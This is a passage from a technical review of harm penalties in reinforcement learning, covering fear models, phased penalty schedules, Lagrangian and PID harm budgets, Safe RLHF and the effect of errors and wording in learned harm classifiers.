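| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 250 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

The paper's pseudocode does not match its text. In the pseudocode, λₜ applies only when the next state ends the episode, and the target is then r − λₜ. For every other next state, the agent subtracts λF(s′) at full strength from the first update. But Lipton and colleagues write that they phased the factor in from 0 to λ in all their experiments, which suggests that they used λₜ in both cases.

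The difference matters most at the start of training. Suppose λ = 0.5 and the untrained fear model outputs 0.5 for every state. At step 10, the pseudocode subtracts 0.25 from the target for an ordinary state but only 0.005 from the target for a fatal one. Until the fear model improves or the agent learns how much reward survival brings, the penalties make dying look better than surviving.

The pseudocode also computes λₜ from the current step, not the step when an experience occurred. If the agent dies at step 50 and learns from that death again at step 1,000, it subtracts the full λ. The penalty for early mistakes therefore doesn't stay low, as long as the agent still has them stored. A designer with a harm prior can do the same by storing the task reward and the harm score separately and combining them at each update.

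Phasing the penalty in gradually loses less useful information with a fear model than with a harm prior, because the fear model's outputs are random at first. A low initial weight on the fear model mostly suppresses noise, whereas a low weight on the harm prior lets the agent ignore scores that are informative from the first step.

### Five environments

| Environment | Catastrophe | Fear radius | λ | Result compared with an ordinary DQN |
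|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | Falling off a hill | 5 | 40 | No more catastrophes after at most 14 runs, while the DQN kept having them |
| Cart-Pole | Dropping a pole or leaving the screen | 20 | Not given | Much better |
| Seaquest | Losing a life | 5 | 0.5 | Higher reward, similar rate of catastrophes |
| Asteroids | Losing a life | 5 | 0.5 | Higher reward, fewer catastrophes |
| Freeway | Losing a life | 5 | 0.5 | Learned to score, while the DQN earned nothing |

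Lipton and colleagues designed Adventure Seeker to provoke forgetting. The agent moves left or right on a slope and earns more reward the higher it stands, up to 1 per step, but falls off if it goes too far. The DQN quickly learned to turn back near the edge, but with further training it began always moving right. For the agent with intrinsic fear, the penalty weight reached its full value of 40 after 1,000 steps. If the weight rose linearly, it passed the largest single-step reward after 25 steps, so the penalty was weak only briefly.

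Cart-Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, shows why the fear radius matters. With a short radius, the agent survived for millions of steps in some runs and had many catastrophes in others. In the bad runs, the fear model's output rose above zero only in the last five moves, when it was too late to recover. In the good runs, the output was often between 0.1 and 0.5, so the agent received a warning earlier.

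In Seaquest, a diving game, the agent scored more but died about as often. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have found a way of playing in which the points gained outweigh the penalty for lost lives, which is possible because the penalty is finite. In Freeway, a chicken earns points only by crossing a busy road, and the penalty for being hit helped the agent learn before it had scored. So an early penalty can also speed up learning where rewards are rare.

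These results support the fear model more than the schedule. Lipton and colleagues report that training with larger weights was more stable when the weights were phased in over many episodes, but they give no results for an agent with a constant λ. They did try replaying catastrophes to the DQN more often, without a fear model, and this did not help.

### Limits on the lost reward

Lipton and colleagues prove two theorems about how much reward an agent can lose because of a fear penalty. Both concern the optimal policy for a fixed λ, so a designer cannot use them to choose a schedule.

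One theorem covers an accurate fear model. Let π* be the best policy without the penalty and π̃ the best policy with it. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and π* is in a danger state with probability at most ε, then

η(π̃) ≥ η(π*) − λε

where η is the average reward per step (with later steps discounted if γ is below 1). With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.02, the penalty costs the agent at most 0.01 per step, or 1% of the largest possible reward.

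The penalty lowers the reward of π* by at most λε. The policy π̃ is optimal under the penalty, so its penalized reward is at least that of π*, and removing the penalty can't lower its reward.

The guarantee becomes useless when the best policy often enters danger states or λ is large. At the λ of 40 used in Adventure Seeker, ε must be below 0.025 for the limit to be less than 1, the whole range of the reward. The assumption that ε is small often fails for moral harm. In *Zork I*, for example, the player scores points by taking things from someone else's house, and the agent's designer wants it to give up that reward. If the best policy spent 30% of its time in flagged states and λ were 10, the limit would be 3, which is more than the agent could lose anyway.

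The same proof works for graded scores if ε is replaced by the average score along the best policy. If a noisy prior gives each harmless action a score of 0.3 and λ is 0.5, the agent may lose up to 0.15 per step even though the best policy does no harm.

Lipton and colleagues' other theorem covers a fear model trained on N labelled examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss compared with an agent that has a perfect fear model is

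L = O( λ · (1 − γ)/(1 − γₚ) · (V + log(1/δ))/N + (γ − γₚ)/(1 − γₚ) )

Here O(…) means "at most a constant times", V is the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a pattern the fear model can fit, and γₚ is the discount factor the agent plans with, which may be lower than the true γ. If the two discount factors are equal, the last term is zero and doubling the data halves the limit. Only then does the loss vanish as N grows, though Lipton and colleagues state this result without the condition. With γ = 0.99 and γₚ = 0.95, the last term is 0.8 however much data the model has.

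The proof also uses a large constant, 3,200. With λ = 0.5 and V = 1,000, the fear model needs more than 1.6 million examples before the limit falls below 1, and neural networks usually have a much higher V. The examples must also come from the states the agent visits. A harm prior trained on stories doesn't meet that condition, and more stories would not necessarily reduce its errors in a game.

### Alternating between the task and morality

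Shi, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Stay Moral and Explore*, separate the two kinds of learning in time. Their agent, MorAL, plays Jiminy Cricket games, and Shi (2025), in *Towards Capable and Ethical Text-based Game Agents*, describes it in detail. It builds on CALM, and training repeats this cycle:

1. In task learning, the agent plays and its Q-network learns from the game's points alone. The agent keeps up to 50 of its best attempts, those with the highest scores and fewest steps.
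2. In morality learning, which takes place every 2,000 steps once the agent has stored 35 attempts, the language model that proposes commands learns to imitate them. A harm prior, RoBERTa-large trained on ETHICS, scores each command, and a command with a high harm score has less influence.

The loss for a command a in context x is

−cᵢ · (1 − h(x, a)) · log P(a | x), with cᵢ = 10(1 − 0.05i)

where i counts the rounds of morality learning. GALAD uses the same formula with a constant factor of 10, but learns from recorded games instead of its own attempts. MorAL's factor shrinks from 9.5 in the first round to 5 in the tenth and 0 in the twentieth, so its moral training fades where the fear penalty grows. The factor also multiplies the whole loss, so imitation fades along with the moral weighting.

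Training lasts 50,000 steps, which leaves room for up to 25 rounds. If the schedule is applied exactly as described, the factor becomes negative after the twentieth round, and the language model would then learn to avoid the agent's best commands. Shi does not mention a lower limit on the factor, but the program may have one, or the rounds may start late enough that the factor never becomes negative.

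When the agent picks a command, it weights the Q-network's probabilities at 0.86 and the morally trained language model's at 0.14. If the Q-network would threaten the watchman 95% of the time and the language model never would, the agent still threatens him 82% of the time. Once an episode runs longer than the longest stored attempt, the agent follows the Q-network alone. Shi does this to keep the agent exploring, but it removes some of the moral guidance when the agent is likely to be somewhere new.

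The results are averages over 15 games:

| Agent | Immorality | Percent Completion |
|---|---|---|
| CALM, no conditioning | 3.35 | 4.96 |
| Reward shaping | 2.56 | 4.92 |
| Policy shaping | 2.23 | 4.90 |
| MorAL | 2.11 | 5.83 |
| MorAL, Q-network alone chooses | 2.81 | 6.78 |
| MorAL, Q-network alone chooses, no harm scores | 3.62 | 7.16 |

MorAL did 5% less harm than policy shaping and completed 19% more of the games. But most of the difference in harm comes from *Zork I*, where MorAL scored 2.86 for Immorality and policy shaping scored 4.32. Across the other 14 games, the two agents did almost the same amount of harm, and MorAL did more in six of them. The comparison may also favour MorAL, because the figures for the other agents appear to come from Hendrycks and colleagues' original runs, which lasted at most 15,000 steps.

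Comparing the versions of MorAL with each other is fairer. The agent had the highest completion and did the most harm when it imitated its own best attempts without any moral influence. Adding the harm scores to the loss cut Immorality by 22%, and mixing the language model into the choice of command cut it by another 25%. Together, the two changes lowered completion by 19%. None of the versions changes the interval between rounds or the fading factor, so the experiment doesn't show whether alternating works better than learning both at once. The figures cover only the last 50 episodes, so they leave out harm done earlier in training.

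Shi's thesis also describes a version in which people rate some of the stored commands between rounds of play. Both the language model and the harm prior learn from these ratings, so the prior itself changes during training.

### Comparing schedules

Recent work on robots often trains the agent on the task before adding the penalty. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a simulated quadrotor with a penalty for leaving a safe region, but starts from a policy that learned to fly without the penalty, to avoid poor exploration. Other methods adjust the penalty's weight according to the measured harm. In *Safety Modulation*, Zhang and Guo (2025) multiply the reward by a factor that falls to zero as the expected total harm reaches a fixed limit and turns negative beyond it.

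*PACT* (2026), which makes robot-arm policies safer, raises the penalty in stages. Each stage balances the penalty against staying close to the policy from the stage before. The paper proves that if every stage finds its exact optimum, the policy is

π(a | s) ∝ μ(a | s) · exp(−ηλc(s, a))

where μ is the starting policy, c is the cost of the action, and η rises from 0 to 1. Suppose the starting policy threatens the watchman 95% of the time and asks him otherwise, with costs of 0.9 and 0.1 and λ = 5. In four equal stages, the share of threats falls to 87%, 72%, 49% and 26%. A single jump to full strength also ends at 26%. In this setting the schedule affects the final policy only because real training falls short of the exact optimum.

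The result depends heavily on the starting policy, however. If earlier training had reduced requests to one in 22,000, the same penalty would leave threats at 99.8%. If the agent never asked, no finite penalty would make it ask.

Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, compared schedules directly. Their simulated robots learn a task first, and then also learn to avoid faults such as jerky movement and wasted effort. The reward is

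r = (1 − w) · r_task + w · r_behaviour

which corresponds to a penalty weight of w/(1 − w), or one third at w = 0.25. The weight w stays at 0 until progress on the task levels off, then rises in a straight line over 200,000 steps.

On four manipulation tasks, agents trained with a phased-in penalty succeeded 97.6% of the time when the final weight w was 0.25, compared with 62.1% for agents trained on the full reward from the start. With a final w of 0.75, both groups almost always failed, so phasing in a penalty doesn't help when the weight is too high.

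Freitag and colleagues then varied the schedule in five environments, keeping the final weight at 0.5. Switching after 500,000 or 1,000,000 steps worked about as well as waiting for progress to level off. Switching after 250,000 steps did worse, but still better than using the full reward from the start. Raising w gradually, over up to 200,000 steps, worked only slightly better than raising it at once. Two other rules started the second stage only when the agent reached a fixed level of performance, which never happened in one environment. A harm penalty phased in by such a rule might also never start.

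*SafeExplorer* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a simulated four-legged robot, but its schedule controls the radius within which a recovery system intervenes rather than a penalty weight. Over ten runs per schedule, the robot fell an average of 1,058 times with a linear schedule and 1,120 times with a logarithmic one, a difference well within the variation between runs. It fell 5,796 times when the radius changed in four sudden jumps. With the full radius from the start, it fell 30,305 times and earned about a tenth of the reward. Sudden changes did little damage in Freitag and colleagues' experiments, so a schedule that works for one kind of safety measure may not suit another.

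Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a penalty from a learned harm prior. The robot experiments are an imperfect substitute, because a jerky movement in a simulation hurts no one and Freitag and colleagues judge their schedules by performance at the end of training. A test for harm penalties would have to keep the prior, the final weight and the number of steps the same. It would also have to count harm throughout training, because a late penalty could produce the best final policy and still lead to the most harm in total.

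## Letting a harm budget set the weight

A designer can set a harm budget d instead of choosing λ or a schedule for it. Training then raises λ when the agent's measured harm is above d and lowers it when the harm is below d. The designer has to decide how much measured harm is acceptable, but no longer has to guess how many points of task reward a unit of harm is worth.

### The constrained problem

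Let T(π) and H(π) be the expected task reward and total harm score per episode under policy π. The problem is to

maximise T(π) subject to H(π) ≤ d

The usual method combines the two quantities in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = T(π) − λ(H(π) − d)

Training maximizes L over policies and minimizes it over weights λ ≥ 0. Suppose the harm budget is 1. A policy that earns 10 points with a harm score of 3 has L = 10 − 2λ, which falls without limit as λ grows. A policy that earns 6 points with a harm score of 0.5 has L = 6 + 0.5λ, which is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the task reward. Ranking policies by their smallest L therefore puts every policy within the budget above every policy over it, and orders those within the budget by task reward.

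For a given λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the agent still trains on r − λh. Only the rule for λ is new. The slope of L with respect to λ is d − H(π), and a small step downhill gives the update

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĥ − d))

where Ĥ is the average harm score in the latest batch of episodes and η is the step size. With η = 0.1, d = 1 and a starting weight of 0, five batches might go as follows:

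| Measured harm Ĥ | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | +0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | +0.1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.75 |

If harm stayed at 0.5, λ would reach 0 after 15 more updates, so the penalty disappears if the agent stays within the limit without it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violating the limit.

In the example of the safe, the agent switches from threatening (harm 0.9) to asking (harm 0.1) at λ = 7.5. Suppose the budget is 0.5, η = 1, λ is updated once per episode, and the agent always makes the better choice for the current λ. While the agent threatens, λ rises from 0 by 0.4 per episode and reaches 7.6 after 19 episodes. The agent then asks, λ falls to 7.2, and the agent threatens again, so λ keeps alternating around 7.5 without anyone having to calculate that value in advance. If the game's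 rewards were ten times as large, λ would also reach the new break-even weight of 75, but only after 188 episodes of threats.

Averaged over training, the agent now threatens in half of its episodes, as the budget allows. At any given moment, though, it either always threatens or always asks, so stopping training at the wrong moment produces an agent that always threatens. Guarantees about the average of all the policies in training don't rule this out. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the problem for language models with a modified update under which the final policy converges.

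### Delay, overshoot and PID control

Real agents take time to change their behaviour. Suppose the agent in the example keeps threatening for 50 episodes after λ passes 7.5, by which time λ has climbed to about 27.5. Once the agent starts asking, λ takes another 50 episodes to come back down, and the agent stays well below its budget during that time. If it then returns to threats, the cycle repeats.

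*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains this with control theory. The update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. The sum grows as long as harm is above the budget, even if harm is falling fast, so λ peaks only when harm gets back to d. A larger η makes λ react sooner, but proofs that the method converges have relied on λ changing more slowly than the policy. The agent may therefore violate the budget many times before the penalty takes full effect.

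Their remedy is a PID controller, a common device in engineering that adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral one. After each batch it computes

λ = max(0, K_P(Ĥ − d) + K_I · I + K_D · max(0, Ĥ − Ĥ_prev))

where I is the running sum of Ĥ − d (never below 0), Ĥ_prev is the previous measurement, and the three K values set the strength of each term. With K_P = K_D = 0, this is the ordinary update with η = K_I, apart from the starting value.

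The proportional term responds to the current violation. With K_I = 0.1, K_P = 0.2 and K_D = 0, the five measurements in the table give weights of 1.2, 1.3, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.65. The weight is higher at the start, when harm is worst, and starts to fall before harm reaches the budget. The derivative term responds to rising harm. If harm rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while still within the budget, K_D = 0.5 adds 0.3 to the weight.

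Stooke and colleagues tested the controller in Safety Gym, a set of simulated worlds where robots earn reward for reaching goals and incur a cost for touching hazards. The ordinary update oscillated or overshot in most worlds. In a difficult task with a four-legged robot, adding the proportional term damped the oscillations at all four cost limits they tried, and the derivative term removed the overshoot. Raising K_I also stopped the oscillations, but at K_I = 0.1 the weight swung between extremes and the robot earned less reward.

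The combined objective is also divided by 1 + λ so that a large λ doesn't cause destructively large updates. At λ = 9, task reward has a weight of 0.1 and harm has a weight of 0.9.

The advantage of PID control may depend on the task and on tuning. *Saute RL* (2022), whose method aims to keep almost every episode within its limit, reports no significant difference between PID and the ordinary update, even after considerable tuning. In a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, PID had a lower average cost during training (13.7 compared with 16.7). But a budget for the average doesn't limit individual episodes, and PID's worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83, compared with 64 for the ordinary update.

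### An adjusted weight compared with fixed weights

In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (RCPO), Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) combine the update for the penalty weight λ with an actor-critic agent. The critic learns fastest, from r − λc, where r is the reward and c the cost of each step. The actor learns more slowly, and λ changes most slowly of all. The update for λ checks the designer's limit against real episodes, even if the critic learns from a discounted sum of costs. They prove that training reaches a policy within the limit, provided that every local minimum of the discounted cost is within it.

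In their main experiment, six simulated robots earned reward for moving while keeping their average motor torque below 25%. Tessler and colleagues compared RCPO with fixed weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. Each cell gives the torque, then the reward:

| Robot | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 100 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 2.4%, 12 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |
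| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 14.3%, 329 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 30.5%, 119 | 24.3%, 606 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, 0 | 13.9%, −2 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 16.7%, 957 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

No single fixed weight suited every robot. At λ = 0.1, the ant earned most of its usual reward, the half-cheetah earned nothing and the swimmer exceeded the limit. RCPO ended close to the limit on five of the six robots, though slightly above it on three.

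The figures are weaker evidence that RCPO beats a well-chosen fixed weight. Every robot exceeded the torque limit with a weight of 0.00001, and the next weight tested was 10,000 times larger, so a good weight for the half-cheetah may lie in between. The walker met the limit with no penalty and earned more than five times as much reward as it did with RCPO. The ant finished far below its limit, where the update should have been lowering λ, so its training had probably not settled. Tessler and colleagues also gradually reduced the step size for λ to avoid oscillations, so the method still needs tuning.

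### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied the method to language models with a learned measure of harm. Their starting point is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from a reward model trained on people's preferences between answers. Safe RLHF uses two such models, and each training round has four steps:

1. The language model writes several answers to each prompt.
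2. Crowdworkers rank the answers for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. They also label each answer as safe or unsafe, and an answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violations.
3. A reward model learns the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model learns the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.
4. The language model trains on the reward minus λ times the cost, while λ changes with the average cost.

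The safety labels give the cost model a meaningful zero point, which ranking alone would leave arbitrary. The training loss ranks the answers and also pushes the scores of unsafe ones above 0 and safe ones below 0. A designer can therefore set a budget of 0 and know roughly what it means.

Dai and colleagues update the logarithm of the weight:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(Ĉ − d)

Here Ĉ is a moving average of the cost and α is the step size. The weight λ stays positive. With α = 0.04 and an average cost 2 above the budget, a weight of 1 rises to 1.083, but a weight of 0.1 rises only to 0.1008. If λ has fallen far, it therefore recovers slowly when harm returns. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same update for models that also take images as input.

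Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, and trained it for three rounds, with a budget of 0 in the first and −3 in the other two. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. Human ratings of helpfulness also rose. These human judgments are stronger evidence than a fall in the cost model's scores, although the same crowdworkers also provided the training labels. The improvement cannot be attributed to the adjusted weight alone, because from the second round on, researchers attacked the model to find new weaknesses and added the prompts that worked to the training data.

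A separate experiment tested seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, and GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with Alpaca's. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but improved the model less than Safe RLHF did. If λ settles at some value, a fixed weight equal to that value has the same best policy, so any advantage of Safe RLHF must come from finding the value or from the way λ changes during training. Dai and colleagues do not report a fixed-weight run at the value where λ settled, which would have separated these two explanations.

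The cost model ordered 74% to 76% of test pairs correctly across the three rounds. It classified 95.6% of answers correctly as safe or unsafe in the first round and about 85% in the next two. Before each round, it learned from fresh labels on the language model's own answers, unlike a fixed harm prior.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of 0 or less, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. Because costs can be negative, harmless answers can offset harmful ones. If nine answers cost −5 each and the tenth costs 15, the average is −3, which is within the budget of the later rounds.

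### Sensitivity to settings

Recent studies still report the problems that Stooke and colleagues described. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) point out that results depend crucially on λ and that there is little empirical evidence on how robust automatic updates are. According to *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), progress can be slow and depends on the step size for λ relative to the policy's, and harm often oscillates near the limit. *LOCU* (2026), which deals with several limits at once, reports that results are also sensitive to the starting value of λ and that choosing the three PID strengths is a practical bottleneck. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances,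 and treats the ordinary and PID updates as special cases of it. The evidence for this controller so far comes from simulations.

The starting value of λ and the step sizes must also grow with the scale of the task reward. Stooke and colleagues avoided this by rescaling the harm term so that reward and harm had equal influence on the policy at λ = 1. Learning was then almost identical whether rewards were multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10.

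A related problem affects group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way of training language models. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a designer subtracts the harm penalty before this normalization, the influence of harm does not grow in proportion to its weight, λ. Suppose that, within a group, rewards have a standard deviation of 1, harm scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated. At λ = 1, the combined signal has a standard deviation of 1.12, so the reward's influence is 1/1.12 = 0.89 and harm's is 0.5/1.12 = 0.45. At λ = 4, the standard deviation is 2.24 and the two influences swap. Quadrupling λ therefore only doubles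 harm's influence, and it halves the reward's. With several limits, raising the weight on one also reduces the influence of the others.

Girgis and colleagues instead standardise reward and harm separately and apply the weights afterwards. This made training more stable in a small grid world, where the agent was allowed to step on lava or run its battery low in at most 1% of episodes. They also report that models kept to their limits better in a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, with no loss of performance. They acknowledge that the method no longer optimises the original Lagrangian exactly. It could also amplify noise from a harm prior. If all the answers in a group score between 0.30 and 0.32, dividing by the small standard deviation gives these differences as much influence as those between a harmless answer and a dangerous one. Girgis and colleagues used yes-or-no costs, which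 avoid this particular problem.

In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), researchers first trained a language model at a fixed weight of 2, then let the weight λ adjust for 20 training steps. The weight rose while the cost was above the budget and fell once it was below. As expected, a larger budget made the model more helpful and less harmless. The researchers settled on a budget of 1.495, which can't be compared with the −3 of Safe RLHF unless both methods measure cost on the same scale.

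Some designers do not adjust the weight. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), for example, returns to a fixed penalty. But *SafeDojo* (2026) adjusts the weight for robot-control models because a fixed weight sets no explicit limit on harm.

### A budget limits the score, not the harm

The constraint H(π) ≤ d limits harm as the learned model scores it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) replaces the true cost with one predicted by a language model throughout training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) adjusts λ using a cost learned from human preferences. An agent trained this way can stay within its budget and still do harm that the model misses, or exceed the budget without doing any harm.

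False positives can make a budget unreachable. Suppose a harm prior wrongly flags 10% of harmless actions, each flag adds 1 to the measured harm, and an episode has 100 actions. The false positive rate and episode length match the rate and maximum length in the experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues. A harmless episode then has a measured harm of about 10. If the budget is 1 and every available policy has this rate of false alarms, λ rises by 0.1 × (10 − 1) = 0.9 per update at η = 0.1. After 1,000 updates, λ is 900 and still growing. With the division by 1 + λ, task reward then has a weight of about 0.1%, and the agent would learn almost nothing about its task. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) contains the general proof that λ goes to infinity if no policy can meet the limit, because the update is always positive.

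If idling has a harm score of 0, the agent can meet the budget, but not by working normally. Suppose an episode of harmless work earns 5 points and false alarms give it a harm score of 10. Working is then worth 5 − 10λ, so the agent stops once λ exceeds 0.5. Each episode of work raises λ by 0.9 and each idle episode lowers it by 0.1. The agent therefore works in about one episode out of ten, which keeps the average harm score at the budget of 1. It loses nine-tenths of its reward even though the work is harmless. An agent can sometimes avoid this loss by finding a way to do the task that triggers few false alarms, but not if the task requires flagged actions.

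The value of λ can show the designer when a harm budget is hard or impossible to meet. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a method for automated driving, a weight of zero means the vehicle is safe, a finite weight above zero means it is at the limit, and an infinite weight means it can't meet the limit. In practice, the program treats any weight above a set level as infinite. Tessler and colleagues cap λ when they can't guarantee that a policy within the limit exists. The cap lets training continue, but once λ reaches it, the penalty is fixed and no longer enforces the budget. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes an algorithm that, when no policy can meet the limit, approaches the policy that comes closest. With a noisy harm prior, that policy may again do very little.

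### Setting the budget from harmless play

To set the budget d, a designer first needs to know what score the harm prior gives harmless behaviour. People can label a set of episodes, keep those without harm, and run the harm prior on them. The average total score per episode is the baseline, and the budget should be that baseline plus an allowance for real harm.

If an episode has n actions, m of them harmful, and the prior flags a share t of harmful actions and a share f of harmless ones, the expected score is

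H = nf + m(t − f)

With n = 100, f = 0.1 and t = 0.4, the baseline is 10 and each harmful action adds only 0.3, because it replaces an action that might have been flagged anyway. A designer who tolerates one harmful action per episode would set d = 10.3.

This calculation is sensitive to the baseline. If the agent's harmless actions trigger false alarms 9% of the time instead of 10%, the same budget allows 1.3/0.31, or about four harmful actions per episode. If the agent learns to finish in 50 actions, the baseline falls to 5 and the budget allows almost 18. A limit on the average score per action, here 0.103, corrects for episode length, but an agent could then lower its average by adding actions that the prior scores at 0. The harmless episodes should therefore come from an agent that plays much like the one in training, and the designer should measure the baseline again when the training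 agent's play changes.

The measurement also has to be precise. If flags occur independently, the score of a harmless episode has a standard deviation of 3. Averaging over 64 episodes reduces this to about 0.4, which is more than the allowance of 0.3, so λ would respond mostly to chance. With 900 episodes, it falls to 0.1. Raising the threshold τ also helps if it removes more false alarms than correct flags.

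Another option is to subtract the baseline inside the update. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) does this with a model that scores images for danger. The weight λ responds to the true cost minus its budget, plus a scaled second term, the average danger score minus a reference level. If the designer sets the reference level to the usual score for safe behaviour, a score at that level has no effect on λ. The update still includes the true cost, so the constraint doesn't depend entirely on the learned score. Many tasks with moral harms have no true cost to measure during training, but people can label a sample of the trained agent's episodes. If they find more harm than the allowance permits, the designer can lower d and train again.

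## Errors in the harm prior

A fixed weight, a schedule and a harm budget all act on the score the harm prior gives, so none of them can correct a wrong score. The effect of an error on the agent depends partly on whether the error repeats. Suppose the score is

h = h* + b + e

where h* is the score the action should have, b is an error that is the same every time the action comes up, and e is noise that averages zero. An agent trained on r − λh learns from many steps, so the noise mostly cancels and the action's value ends up wrong by about λb. With λ = 10, an error of b = 0.1 costs a harmless action one point each time the agent takes it, however long training lasts. An agent with policy shaping applies a fresh score at every choice, so the noise also affects what it does.

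### Wording

Al Nahian and colleagues had 50 crowd workers describe the actions in their text games and kept three descriptions of each action. In their main experiments, the program picked one of the three at random whenever the agent acted. In another experiment, they trained GG-mix, the agent that multiplies its reward by the classifier's scores, on one set of descriptions at a time. In Superhero World, using the same classifier throughout, two of the sets produced an agent that strongly preferred acceptable actions. With the third set, the classifier labeled some actions the opposite way from the researchers, and the agent learned a mix of acceptable and unacceptable conduct.

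The classifier's average confidences show how little separates good conduct from bad:

| Action | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 |
| Join the meeting | 0.334 | 0.244 |
| Avoid the meeting | 0.359 | 0.211 |
| Beat the informant | 0.266 | 0.290 |
| Go north | 0.274 | 0.310 |

If a designer used the right-hand column as h with λ = 10, the penalty for annoying teammates would be only 0.18 points larger than the penalty for helping them. Of the 36 actions that Al Nahian and colleagues list, only five score higher for unacceptable than for acceptable: beating the informant, and walking north, south, east and west. Individual wordings can score worse than these averages, and one description of going north scored 0.471 for unacceptable. The agents' raw scores may separate the actions better.

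The obvious remedy is to average the scores from several wordings. Suppose three descriptions of a harmless action score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, and the threshold is τ = 0.5. If the program picks a description at random, policy shaping penalises the action about a third of the time. If it uses the average, 0.43, it never does. Al Nahian and colleagues' results offer some indirect evidence that averaging works. With random wordings, GG-mix almost always took the peaceful route in Superhero World, although one of the three sets of wordings misled it when used alone. GG-mix learns from its reward, so the good wordings could outweigh the bad ones over many steps. GG-shaped, which applies the scores when it chooses an action, was inconsistent in the same world. Averaging cannot help if most of the wordings are wrong.

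Text games accept several verbs for the same act, such as "throw" and "discard". Policy shaping prevents a harmful act only if the prior flags every wording the agent might propose. If the prior misses each of three wordings 20% of the time, independently, it misses at least one 49% of the time. A designer who knows which commands the game treats as equivalent can fix this by giving all of them the group's average score.

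General language models now give fairly stable moral verdicts when the wording changes slightly. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum and asked four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to choose among five verdicts about who was at fault. Removing a sentence, or adding or changing an irrelevant detail, altered 7.5% of the verdicts. This is no more than chance variation, since the models gave differing verdicts across three runs on 8.3% of the unchanged dilemmas. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five newer model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each gave the same yes-or-no verdict on at least nine of ten rephrased pairs, though with only ten pairs, each figure is uncertain by about 20 percentage points.

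Larger changes in how a scene is told have more effect. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold the dilemmas from another point of view, 24.3% of verdicts changed, although two reviewers who checked 100 altered dilemmas, sampled from every kind of alteration, found the central conflict intact in all of them. A designer who switches a prior's input from "I take the key" to "He takes the key" should therefore measure its error rates again. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that rewriting chatbot answers as stories raised the share of harmful answers that three harm classifiers missed by 12, 20 and 24 percentage points. Text games present everything as a story, so a prior may miss more harm in them too. Rewriting the answers as bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of every classifier tested, so reducing a scene to plain facts before scoring it may help.

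To check a prior for errors caused by wording, a designer can describe each action in a sample in several ways and count the actions whose descriptions receive scores on both sides of the threshold.

### Missing context

Hendrycks and colleagues' harm prior takes only the command as input, so "I light the match" gets the same score in a kitchen as in a room full of gas.

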